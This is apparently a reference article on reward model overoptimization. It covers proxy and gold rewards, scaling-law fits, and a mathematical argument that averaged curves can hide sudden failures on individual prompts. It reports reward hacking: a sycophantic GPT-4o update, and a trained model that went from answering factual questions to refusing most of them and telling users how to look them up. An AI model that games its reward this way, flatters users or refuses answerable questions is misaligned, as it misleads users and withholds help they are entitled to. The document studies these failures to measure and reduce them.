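# Averaged overoptimization curves and sudden failures on individual prompts

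## Overoptimization curves and what is averaged in them

Reward model overoptimization occurs when developers optimize a language model for a score that only approximates what they want. The answers improve with the score up to a point, after which the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers usually plot answer quality against the amount of optimization, which gives a smooth hump.

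Almost every overoptimization curve plots a mean over many prompts, the texts that users give the model. The mean can fall gradually because the answers to each prompt slowly get worse, or because individual prompts fail abruptly at different amounts of optimization. The difference matters to a developer who uses the curve to decide how much to optimize, since each user sees the answer to one prompt.

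### Proxy reward and gold reward

The score usually comes from a reward model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a neural network learns to predict their choices. The trained network can then score any answer. Developers optimize the language model for that score because asking people to check every answer would cost too much. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

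The proxy reward is the score that developers optimize. True quality is hard to measure at scale, so experimenters substitute a gold reward, a second score that is not optimized. The gold reward may come from a much larger reward model or from a stronger language model acting as judge. Overoptimization occurs when further optimization raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward. The reward gap is the proxy reward minus the gold reward.

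Overoptimization differs from overfitting, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF. An overfitted model does well on examples it has seen and badly on new ones by the same measure, whereas an overoptimized model scores better on the proxy even on new prompts, and the problem is the proxy itself. Lambert's example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI shipped on April 25, 2025 and rolled back three days later because the model would validate nearly anything a user said. A training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had outweighed the other rewards. The new model did well on offline benchmarks and trial users preferred it, though expert testers thought it "felt off".

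### Measuring the amount of optimization

The simplest way to optimize against a proxy is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. There is no optimization at n = 1, and it gets stronger as n grows. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model itself. Over many training steps, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

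Researchers compare amounts of optimization pressure using the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For one prompt, it is the average of log(p_new(y) / p_old(y)) over answers y from the optimized model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a special case in which optimization only restricts the model to a set of answers that it originally produced with probability p, so the divergence is −log p. Best-of-n roughly restricts the model to its top 1/n of answers, which would give a divergence of log n. The usual formula gives a slightly smaller value, log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000.

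*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, the model can at most always give the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The paper defines the divergence for each prompt and then averages over prompts, so the horizontal axis of an overoptimization graph hides variation between prompts too. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9 nats for every prompt, but the true divergence may be close to zero for a prompt with one obvious short answer.

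### The scaling laws of 2022

Later work builds on the overoptimization curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements to trace these curves would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model marked the answer it scored higher in each pair. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized language models against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout.

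Two short formulas fitted the mean gold reward. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold reward set to zero at the start, they are:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α determines the early gains and β the later losses. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more slowly. Its formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues thought it probably fails near the starting point, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. The coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, and for reinforcement learning a single α fitted all sizes. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves peaked later and higher. Proxy rewards were harder to model than gold rewards.

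The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it fits data collected after it was chosen. Gao and colleagues settled on it when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the curve fitted to the earlier data extrapolated well. This is good reason to believe that the mean behaves regularly, but the test covered only the mean. Gao and colleagues noted beside one sample question that single questions do not follow such a clean trend, and they advised caution in extrapolating to more capable models. When someone in a forum thread asked whether the answers had changed in character under heavier optimization, Gao (posting as leogao) pointed to that sample and replied that "we didn't do a lot of qualitative analysis".

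If the proxy equalled the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy reward would partly select for noise, but the expected gold reward would still rise with the proxy, only more slowly. Since the measured gold reward eventually fell, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the link between the two rewards weakens. An exploit is a type of answer with a high proxy reward and a low gold reward.

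### Average curves in 2026

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design at a larger scale and asked how the attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where K is the allowed KL divergence. The reasoning is that a KL divergence of K nats allows a choice among about e^K answers, and the best of that many normally distributed draws lies about √(2K) standard deviations above the mean. But M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, so beyond K ≈ log M the optimizer can no longer learn from the data which answer to prefer. Measured peak gains followed the predicted dependence on M closely, with an R² of 0.99 for the smallest proxy on noiseless comparisons.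 A plain log M fitted that proxy almost as well, so the evidence supports slow growth more strongly than it supports the square root.

Every performance curve in that work is a mean over 128 test prompts. Aouad and colleagues also plotted gold scores for four individual prompts, but as histograms of all 8,192 answers before any selection. All four histograms had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

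The gold score also rises and then falls in reinforcement learning against written rubrics. Each prompt comes with a list of criteria, a language model judges which ones an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a weaker judge supplied this proxy reward, and a stronger judge from another company gave the gold score by grading test answers every 20 training steps. On 1,000 medical prompts, the mean gold score of an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. A constant bias in either judge would shift that judge's whole curve up or down, so it can't explain why the gold score fell while the proxy score rose. However, the stronger judge's errors could change as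 the model changes, and nearly all the results come from single runs.

Yang and colleagues propose the remedy that gives their paper its title, which is to drop a random part of each rubric at every training step, using the same reduced rubric for all answers to a given prompt. With about half the criteria dropped, the mean gold score over steps 400 to 600 was 57.4% on science, against 50.4% without dropout, and 30.1% against 28.2% on medicine. The peak scores barely differed. Yang and colleagues suggest that generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across prompts, so a single trick for meeting them raises reward on all those prompts at once. They offer this explanation as motivation and do not claim to have established it, but if it is right, prompts that share such criteria would tend to fail together.

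The gold reward does not always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models under a penalty on KL divergence. In one run, the mean gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat to step 600, while the proxy reward kept rising. Across their four pairings of model and proxy, 41% to 66% of the final gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. They attribute the plateau to the penalty, which limits how far a model can drift.

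### Three curves that are easy to confuse

In an invented example, a model responds to prompt A with a plain answer 80% of the time (gold reward 0), a good answer 19% of the time (gold reward 1) and an exploit 1% of the time (gold reward −1). The proxy ranks the exploit highest, then the good answer, then the plain one. Prompt B is the same, except that 19.99% of answers are good and 0.01% are exploits.

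Suppose we draw answers to prompt A one at a time, and the first good answer arrives on the 4th draw and the first exploit on the 60th. The best-of-n pick then has gold reward 0 up to n = 3, 1 from n = 4 to 59, and −1 from n = 60 on. This is a realized path, which changes only in jumps. With a new set of draws, the jumps would come at different values of n. The mean over many sets of draws is the expected prompt curve, which here equals 2(1 − q)^n − 0.8^n − 1, where q is the exploit's share of answers. The average curve is the mean of the expected prompt curves over all prompts, in this case two.

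| n | Realized path, prompt A | Expected prompt curve, A | Expected prompt curve, B | Average curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 100 | −1 | −0.27 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | −1 | −1.00 | 0.81 | −0.10 |

At n = 100 the average gold reward is 0.36, but neither prompt is near that value, and no answer to either prompt has a gold reward of 0.36. The expected curves for the two prompts also peak in different places. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use "hacking threshold" for the setting beyond which true reward declines while proxy reward and KL divergence keep growing. This threshold is n = 11 for prompt A, n = 31 for prompt B, and about n = 15 for their average. The flip from mostly good answers to mostly exploits on a single prompt comes later. Exploits become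 the likelier pick at n = 69 on A and near n = 6,900 on B.

Published best-of-n curves average within each prompt as well as across prompts. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. used an estimator that takes a fixed pool of answers to a prompt and computes the mean result over every subset of size n. This smooths each prompt's curve before any averaging across prompts. The smoothing disappears as n approaches the size of the pool, because there is only one subset of that size. At the right-hand end of the curves from Aouad et al., n equals the pool size of 8,192, so each prompt contributes the gold score of a single answer, and any remaining smoothness comes from averaging across the 128 prompts.

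### Three ways to get a smooth average

In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the mean gold score peaked at 31.2%, then fell to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600.

If the decline is gradual, every prompt loses about three points. The average curve then represents each prompt fairly well, apart from differences in scale, so a developer who stops training at its peak stops near the best point for nearly every prompt.

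Under scattered flips, each prompt has its own flip threshold, the amount of optimization at which its answers suddenly become exploits. Perhaps a tenth of the prompts have flipped so far and lost 30 points each, while the rest have lost nothing. More training would flip those too, one after another. The averaged curve looks smooth because the thresholds are spread out, and some prompts may fail before the average peaks.

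Under rare severe failures, the same tenth of prompts has collapsed and the other nine tenths never will, however long training continues. The average can then stay flat or even rise while a small group of prompts does very badly. Something similar happened in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. Across their runs, the mean gold reward ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. But they also asked 300 simple factual questions of a Llama model trained against a Llama proxy. The share it left unanswered rose from 21% before that training to 98% after it, and it usually explained how to look the answer up instead. Correct answers fell from 35% to 2%. The questions came from a separate test set, so the average curve could not reflect the change.

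## The mathematics: gradual decline and sudden flips can give the same average

Sudden flips that happen at different points on different prompts can reproduce both of the formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted to their average curves. The match is exact wherever the fitted curves are positive, except for a stretch near the start of the reinforcement learning curve. This derivation is original to this reference. It proves that the average curve cannot distinguish sudden flips from gradual decline, but it is not evidence that flips happen.

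### The average as a ramp times a surviving share

In the simplest model of a sudden flip, a prompt's gold reward rises linearly as a·d, where d is the square root of the KL divergence, as in the fitted formulas. When d reaches the prompt's flip threshold, the reward drops immediately to 0 and stays there. All prompts share the same slope a, but each has its own threshold.

Write S(d) for the share of prompts that have not yet flipped at d. Those prompts sit at a·d and the others sit at 0, so the average curve is

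R(d) = a · d · S(d).

If prompts climb at different rates, the same equation holds when a is the mean rate and S weights each prompt in proportion to its rate.

Aouad and colleagues proved a bound that makes a straight ramp a reasonable choice. If the gold scores of the original model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, optimization that uses K nats of divergence can raise the mean gold reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), or about 1.41·σ·d. Their theorem concerns a mean over prompts, but the same argument works for a single prompt. The best possible gain on a prompt is therefore a straight line in d, and an imperfect proxy gives a shallower one. On a gold scale with unit variance, the slope a can't exceed about 1.41.

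### Matching the two fitted formulas

Suppose first that the thresholds lie evenly between 0 and some maximum D. The share of unflipped prompts is then 1 − d/D, and

R(d) = a·d·(1 − d/D) = d(a − (a/D)·d).

This is the best-of-n formula, d(α − βd), with α = a and β = a/D. The match is exact from d = 0 to d = D, where the parabola returns to zero. The average peaks at d = D/2, when half of the prompts have flipped and the rest are at twice the average.

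Beyond D the parabola goes negative, while this mixture stays at 0 because every prompt has flipped. The mixture can follow the parabola further if a flipped prompt drops to −c·d instead of 0. Then α is still a, but β becomes (a + c)/D. If α = 1 and β = 1/4, the thresholds must run up to D = 4 when c = 0 and up to D = 8 when c = 1. Both versions give the same average up to d = 4, but at d = 2 half of the prompts have flipped when c = 0 and only a quarter when c = 1. The average curve therefore doesn't determine how many prompts have flipped or how far they fell.

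β also means something different under the two readings. Gao and colleagues interpreted its smooth fall with proxy size as a smooth improvement in the proxy's robustness. If sudden flips produce the curve, a smaller β means that the thresholds extend to larger d, since D = α/β when c = 0. With a bigger proxy, each prompt would then fail at a larger d, but just as suddenly.

For the reinforcement learning formula, d(α − β log d), the thresholds have to lie evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many prompts flip between d = 1 and d = 2 as between d = 2 and d = 4. Let them run from d = 1 to d = e^(α/β). The unflipped share at d is 1 − (β/α) log d, and with a = α the average is

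R(d) = α·d·(1 − (β/α) log d) = d(α − β log d).

The average peaks when the fraction of prompts that have flipped reaches 1 − β/α, which is half if α is twice β and three quarters if α is four times β.

This match fails at both ends. Above d = e^(α/β) the formula is negative, and the remedy is the same as for the parabola. Below d = 1 no prompt has flipped, so the mixture is a straight line of slope α, whereas the formula lies above that line. Starting the thresholds at a smaller value d₀ extends the match down to d₀, but the ramp then needs a slope of α + β log(1/d₀), which is α + 2.3β for d₀ = 0.1. This slope grows without limit as d₀ shrinks and eventually violates the normal-distribution bound. The mismatch near the origin is only weak evidence against flips, because Gao and colleagues doubted their own formula there.

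The rejected alternatives were d(α − β log(1 + d)) and d(α − βd^γ), where γ is an extra fitted parameter. Flips can produce either one. The first requires log(1 + T) to be uniformly distributed between 0 and α/β, where T is the threshold, and the second requires the same of T^γ. If flips cause the decline, choosing among the formulas means choosing among distributions of thresholds.

### A worked example and the variance test

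With a = 1 and D = 4, the average curve is d(1 − d/4). The table gives the mixture at three values of d and the n at which best-of-n would reach each value, according to the usual formula for its divergence.

| d | KL (nats) | n in best-of-n | Share not flipped | Gold reward of unflipped prompts | Average | Variance across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 75% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
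| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 50% | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 | 1.69 |

Now suppose that every prompt declines gradually, following the average curve exactly. The average column is unchanged. At d = 2, the average is 1.0 whether every prompt is at 1.0 or half are at 2.0 and half at 0. But the variance across prompts is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The means alone cannot show this difference, however many prompts are averaged and however small the error bars are.

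The flip model also predicts a variance of a²d²·S(1 − S), which equals R(d)·(a·d − R(d)). The average curve and its initial slope a determine this value, with no free parameter left. At d = 3 the predicted variance is 0.75 × (3 − 0.75), or 1.69.

The variance can be above zero even if no prompt flips, because some prompts may have more to gain than others. Suppose that each prompt follows the smooth curve multiplied by its own constant, and that these constants have mean 1 and variance 1. At d = 2 the variance across prompts is 1, the same as with flips. By d = 3 it has fallen to 0.56, because every prompt's curve has fallen in proportion, whereas with flips it has risen to 1.69. Dividing the variance by the square of the mean distinguishes the two cases. This ratio stays constant if prompts differ only in scale. If they flip, it equals (1 − S)/S, which rises from 1/3 to 1 to 3 over the three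 rows of the table.

Sampling noise is a second complication, and may add about as much variance as the flips would. An experimenter can remove this noise by drawing two independent sets of answers to each prompt and computing the covariance, across prompts, between the gold scores of the two picks. Chance differences between the sets average out, leaving the variance of the expected prompt curves. Some prompts have higher gold scores from the start, so the experimenter has to subtract each prompt's average before optimization first. If the noise has a variance of 1, then 128 prompts, the number in the curves from Aouad and colleagues, would give a standard error of about 0.15 at d = 2, which is small enough to tell a variance of 0 from a variance of 1.

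Psychologists faced the same problem with learning curves. Bower (1961), in *Application of a Model to Paired-Associate Learning*, had 29 people learn whether the response to each of ten letter pairs was 1 or 2. In one model, a learner guesses until they learn the answer to an item all at once, with probability c on every trial. In the other, the chance of an error shrinks by the fraction c on every trial. In both, the average chance of an error on trial n is ½(1 − c)^(n − 1). In the all-or-none model, as with sudden flips, the average falls gradually because the share of items not yet learned, (1 − c)^(n − 1), shrinks with each trial.

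Bower set c to 0.344, the value that gave the observed average of 1.45 errors per item, and then compared the models' other predictions with the data. The all-or-none model predicted a standard deviation of 1.44 errors per item, and the gradual model predicted 1.00. The observed value was 1.37. The order of the errors was stronger evidence. If learning is gradual, a person who makes an error on a late trial should make fewer further errors than one who makes it on an early trial. In 760 learning sequences, the average number of further errors was roughly the same whichever of the first six trials the error fell on, as the all-or-none model predicts.

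The equivalent check for overoptimization is to track the prompts that are still doing well after the average has peaked. If sudden flips cause the decline, the gold reward on those prompts keeps rising at its original slope. In the worked example, it reaches 3 at d = 3, which is four times the average.

### Which average curves flips can produce

The same kind of mixture can reproduce any average curve R(d), not just the two fitted formulas, as long as R(d) is never negative and the ratio R(d)/d starts at a finite value a and never rises. For such a curve, S(d) = R(d)/(a·d) starts at 1, never rises and never falls below 0, so it can be the share of prompts that have not flipped by d. If thresholds are assigned so that a share S(d) of them lies above d, the mixture's average is exactly R(d). If S levels off above zero, the remaining prompts never flip. Conversely, in any mixture of this kind,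 R(d)/d equals a·S(d), which cannot rise.

In *Further Developments on Stochastic Dominance for Convex Combinations of Infinite-Mean Random Variables*, Zeng, Zou and colleagues (2025) call a function anti-star-shaped if it starts at or above zero and its ratio to x never rises as x increases. On a graph, the line from the origin to a point on the curve never gets steeper as the point moves right. Any curve that starts at zero with a finite slope and bends downwards throughout meets this condition, so most plots of overoptimization will meet it, but a curve that starts slowly and then speeds up will not.

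That failure rules out only the straight ramp. If every prompt instead follows the average curve up to its peak and then stays at that level until it flips, the model can reproduce any hump. In the worked example, no prompt would then flip before the average peaks at d = 2. By d = 3 a quarter would have flipped, compared with three quarters under the straight ramp and none if every prompt declines gradually. A developer who knows only that the average has fallen from 1.0 to 0.75 can't tell which of these three accounts is right.

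Psychologists knew the general point long ago. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how people learn rules, cites Estes's warning that a mean curve could arise from an infinite variety of individual curves. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to success rates over repeated attempts, and *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) applies it to training loss.

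### The minimum share of flipped prompts

The average curve does rule some things out. Suppose that a is still 1, the average has fallen back to 0 at d = 4, and only 5% of the prompts have flipped. The other 95% would still be on the ramp, each with a gold reward of 4. For the average to be 0, each flipped prompt would need a gold reward x with 0.95 × 4 + 0.05·x = 0, which gives x = −76. Gao and colleagues scaled their gold scores to unit variance, so −76 is 76 standard deviations below an ordinary answer.

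In general, if no prompt's gold reward can go below −L, the flipped share must be at least

(a·d − R(d)) / (a·d + L).

When d = 4 and the average is 0, at least half of the prompts must have flipped if the floor is −4, and at least 29% if the floor is −10.

When gold scores follow a normal distribution, the argument Aouad and colleagues use to bound how far optimization can raise the gold reward also bounds how far it can lower it. A flipped prompt with σ = 1 therefore cannot average less than −√(2K). In best-of-n, the divergence K on each prompt is at most the value from the usual formula, which is 16 nats at d = 4. The lowest possible average for a flipped prompt is then about −5.7, so at least 41% of the prompts must have flipped. An average of −76 on the flipped prompts would require a divergence of nearly 2,900 nats on each.

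With reinforcement learning, the share of flipped prompts can be smaller, because the usual measurement averages the divergence over prompts and training may change the answers to some prompts much more than others. But each unflipped prompt needs a divergence of at least 8 nats to reach a gold reward of 4. If the average over all prompts is 16 nats, at least a third of the prompts must have flipped, even if the flipped prompts account for all the remaining divergence. At exactly a third, each flipped prompt has a divergence of 32 nats and a gold reward of −8.

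These figures assume that the unflipped prompts climb to 4 and that scores follow a normal distribution. If the unflipped prompts have instead levelled off at 1, the 5% need only fall to −19, and the minimum share in best-of-n drops from 41% to 15%. The normal distribution is also doubtful, because the histograms from Aouad and colleagues show long tails of bad answers, and a long lower tail lets a few prompts pull the average down further. For best-of-n, an experimenter can avoid assuming any distribution, because the procedure picks only from the answers it has drawn. A prompt's score therefore can't fall below the lowest gold score among its saved answers.

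Scores with fixed limits allow the firmest conclusions. In the rubric experiments of Yang and colleagues, the gold score ran from 0% to 100%, so no single prompt could lose more than 100 points. The 22-point fall on science questions therefore means that at least 22% of the test prompts scored lower than at the peak, so a few catastrophic prompts can't explain the decline. The 3-point fall on medical prompts could have happened with only 3% of them getting worse.

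## The theory of a single prompt: how sudden can the change be?

The mixtures in the previous section made each prompt fail instantly at its own threshold. Whether a real optimizer can do this depends on the optimizer. In the simplest case, which can be solved exactly, a prompt has one exploit, which the original model writes with probability p and which gets a higher proxy reward than every other answer. As optimization gets stronger, the exploit's share of the final answers rises from p towards 100%. The width of the flip is the range of optimization strength over which that share goes from 10% to 90%.

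### Best-of-n

Best-of-n returns the exploit whenever at least one of the n draws is the exploit, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1/1000, this probability reaches 10% at an n of about 105, 50% at about 693 and 90% at about 2,300. Going from 10% to 90% takes a 22-fold increase in n, or 3.1 nats on a scale of log n, whatever the value of p. For an exploit with a probability of one in a million, the same rise happens between n = 105,000 and n = 2.3 million, so on a logarithmic axis its curve has the same shape and lies further to the right.

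No other kind of flaw in the proxy can make the change much more sudden. In best-of-n sampling, the highest-scoring of n draws falls below the proxy's quantile u with probability u^n, and the highest of 2n draws does so with probability u^(2n). The difference between the two is at most 1/4, when u^n = 1/2. The worst case is a gold reward that drops from its best value to its worst at exactly that quantile. Doubling n therefore can't change a prompt's expected gold reward by more than a quarter of the distance between its best and worst answers, or 25 points on a gold scale from 0 to 100. Even a tenfold increase in n can't change it by more than about 70 points.

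*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about flaws at the top of the proxy's ranking. If two proxies differ only in the quality of their top fraction δ of answers, their best-of-n curves differ by at most [1 − (1 − δ)^n] times the range of the gold reward. This bound is the exploit formula with δ in place of p. A flaw in the top 1% has little effect until n is near 100, and one in the top 0.001% has little effect until n is near 100,000.

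The same flip gets narrower as the exploit gets rarer when plotted against the square root of the KL divergence, the horizontal axis that Gao and colleagues used. By the usual divergence formula, the flip falls between 1.9 and 2.6 when p is 1/1000, and between 3.25 and 3.7 when p is one in a million. The instant flips in the previous section are therefore an approximation for best-of-n, and the approximation is better for rarer exploits.

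### One set of samples and many

In any single run, the pick still changes in jumps. Best-of-n changes its pick only when a new draw beats every earlier one, and the kth draw does so with probability 1/k. The expected number of different picks over n draws, counting the first, is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about ln n + 0.58. That comes to 7.5 picks by n = 1,000 and 11.6 by n = 60,000. When n doubles, the pick has an even chance of staying the same.

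For the exploit with p = 1/1000, the jump comes when the exploit first appears, and the expected curve for the prompt follows the probability that this has happened by a given n. At n = 693, half of the realized paths have jumped and the rest have not moved, so the expected gold reward is halfway between that of a normal answer and that of an exploit. The expected curve is smooth because it averages over random jump times.

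If an experimenter runs 128 prompts that all have the same exploit with the same probability, and draws one set of answers for each, about 64 will have flipped at n = 693, give or take 6, and the average will fall over the same 3.1 nats. Chance alone can therefore produce a smooth decline over about three nats of log n, so such a decline doesn't show that the prompts differ in vulnerability. A decline over ten nats needs another cause, such as exploits that are common on some prompts and rare on others.

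The usual estimator, which averages over all subsets of one pool, distorts the flip further. If a pool of M answers contains exactly one exploit, a fraction n/M of the subsets of size n include it, so the estimated exploit share rises linearly to 100% at n = M, whatever the true probability is. With M = 1,000 and p = 1/1000, about 37% of pools contain no exploit, and their estimate is zero for every n, although the true share at n = 1,000 is 63%.

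Every point on such a curve comes from the same pool, so the errors at different n go in the same direction. An unlucky pool shifts the whole curve, which looks just as smooth as a correct one. A pool of 8,192 answers, the size Aouad and colleagues used, would contain about eight copies of an exploit with p = 1/1000 on average, and between 4 and 13 in about nine pools out of ten. The estimated midpoint of the flip would be near n = 1,300 with 4 copies and near n = 425 with 13, against a true value of 693. An exploit with p = 1/100,000 would be missing from 92% of pools of this size. Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of its pool, because no finite pool can rule out a later decline.

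### Exponential tilting

Exponential tilting multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(λ × proxy reward), where λ sets the optimization strength, and rescales the results to sum to one. Khalaf and colleagues explain that the tilted distribution exactly maximizes the mean proxy reward minus 1/λ times the KL divergence, which is what reinforcement learning with a KL penalty tries to maximize. Computing the tilted distribution for a real language model is impractical because the rescaling requires a sum over all possible answers.

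Let the exploit's proxy reward exceed that of every other answer by Δ, and let the other answers tie. Tilting multiplies the odds of the exploit by e^(λΔ). Its share reaches 50% at

λ = ln((1 − p)/p) / Δ,

and goes from 10% to 90% over a range of 2 ln 9/Δ, or about 4.4/Δ. With Δ = 1 and p = 1/1000, the flip runs from λ = 4.7 to λ = 9.1. For an exploit with a probability of one in a million it runs from 11.6 to 16.0. The rarer exploit takes longer to appear but flips over the same distance, so its flip is sharper relative to its threshold.

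This also shows how a KL penalty can fail on a single prompt. At full convergence, the exploit has a 2% share with λ = 3 and a 96% share with λ = 10, where the penalty is a little more than three times weaker.

### Policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, the exploit's share also depends on how long training has run. The simplest model has a single parameter θ, and the exploit's probability is q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Policy gradient training moves θ in the direction that increases the mean proxy reward, at a rate proportional to the slope. With t for the number of training steps times the learning rate, and an exact gradient, this gives

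dθ/dt = Δ·q(1 − q), and so dq/dt = Δ·q²(1 − q)².

When q is small, it grows in proportion to q². An answer that the model almost never writes contributes almost nothing to the mean reward, so the gradient barely changes its probability. The equation has an exact solution. The time needed to go from p to q is (G(q) − G(p))/Δ, where

G(q) = 2 ln(q/(1 − q)) − 1/q + 1/(1 − q).

An exploit that starts at probability p = 1/1000 needs about 1,000/Δ units of time to reach 10%, and then about 27/Δ more to reach 90%. If it starts at one in a million, it needs about 1,000,000/Δ to reach 10%, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes about 27/Δ. On a graph against training steps, the rarer exploit would look like a vertical drop after a long period with no visible problem.

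The table gives the exploit's progress for p = 1/1000 and Δ = 1.

| | 10% exploits | 50% exploits | 90% exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n: number of draws, n | 105 | 693 | 2,301 |
| Exponential tilting: λ | 4.7 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| Policy gradient: time, t | 1,000 | 1,013 | 1,026 |
| KL divergence on this prompt, in nats (all three) | 0.37 | 2.8 | 5.9 |

The length of the plateau depends on the kind of gradient. Natural policy gradient, a variant that measures a step by how much it changes the answer probabilities, raises θ at the constant rate Δ. It follows exponential tilting exactly, with λ equal to the elapsed time, and the exploit reaches a 90% share at t = 9.1 instead of 1,026. Real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers per prompt. Most steps at first contain no exploit, and the plateau ends at a random time that depends on when the model first writes one. It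 can end much sooner if training on other prompts makes the exploit more common on this one.

The last row of the table is the same for all three optimizers because the KL divergence depends only on the exploit's share q. In this model the other answers keep their relative proportions, so the divergence is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). It rises from 0 to ln(1/p), here 6.9 nats, and the flip takes up most of that range. A prompt's gold reward would therefore fall fairly steadily when plotted against that prompt's own divergence, even in a policy gradient run where it falls abruptly when plotted against training steps.

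The same fall would look almost vertical on published graphs, where the horizontal axis shows divergence averaged over prompts. If one prompt out of 128 flips while the others don't change, the average divergence rises by only about 0.04 nats between the 10% and 90% points. Whether a flip counts as sudden depends partly on the horizontal axis, so anyone claiming that a prompt "fails suddenly" needs to specify which axis they mean.

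### Exploits that barely outscore good answers

On real prompts, it is rare for one exploit to have a much higher proxy reward than all the other answers while those others are tied. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) computes an exact example with five possible answers. The answer with the highest proxy reward (1.00) has a true reward of only 0.10 and a base probability of 0.5%. The answer with the second-highest proxy reward (0.92) has a true reward of 0.40 and a base probability of 3.5%. The best answer, with a true reward of 0.90 and a base probability of 16%, has only the third-highest proxy reward (0.80).

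Best-of-n reaches a true reward of about 0.68 at n = 8, then falls to 0.29 by n = 100 and ends near 0.10. Exponential tilting peaks at 0.67, at a λ of about 6, and still has a true reward of 0.40 at λ = 20. The two methods differ because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the proxy rewards, while tilting also uses their sizes. The top answer's proxy reward is only 0.08 higher than the runner-up's, so under tilting it doesn't become as likely as the runner-up until λ = 24, and the shift from 10% to 90% between the two takes 4.4/0.08 = 55 units of λ. The size of the lead has no effect on best-of-n, where the top answer's share rises from 10% to 90% between n = 21 and n = 459.

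A learned reward model usually gives overlapping ranges of scores to good and bad answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses this case for a single problem whose answers are either correct or incorrect. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest score among the correct answers exceeds the highest among the incorrect ones. Going from one draw to two raises accuracy if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. At large n, accuracy depends only on which group's scores have the heavier upper tail.

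If both groups have normally distributed scores, accuracy first rises and later falls towards zero when the correct answers have the higher mean, μ_c > μ_w, but the incorrect answers have the larger standard deviation, σ_w > σ_c. Yano and colleagues estimate that the incorrect answers catch up near

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

This gives the scale of the crossover, though accuracy peaks earlier. The exponential makes n* very sensitive to the spread of the scores. With a difference in means of 1, n* is about 260 if the standard deviations differ by 0.30, about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25, and about 270,000 if they differ by 0.20. Prompts with nearly identical score distributions can therefore turn over at values of n a thousand times apart, which is a good reason to expect flip thresholds to be widely scattered on a log scale.

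But the change on each such prompt is slow. Near the crossover, the best incorrect score gains on the best correct score by about (σ_w − σ_c)/√(2 ln n) per nat of log n, while each score varies randomly by about σ/√(2 ln n). The square roots cancel, so the flip takes roughly 4.4·σ/(σ_w − σ_c) nats. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, that is about 20 nats, far more than any experiment could cover. Even a single prompt of this kind therefore declines gradually, and the three-nat flip occurs with exploits that clearly outscore everything else.

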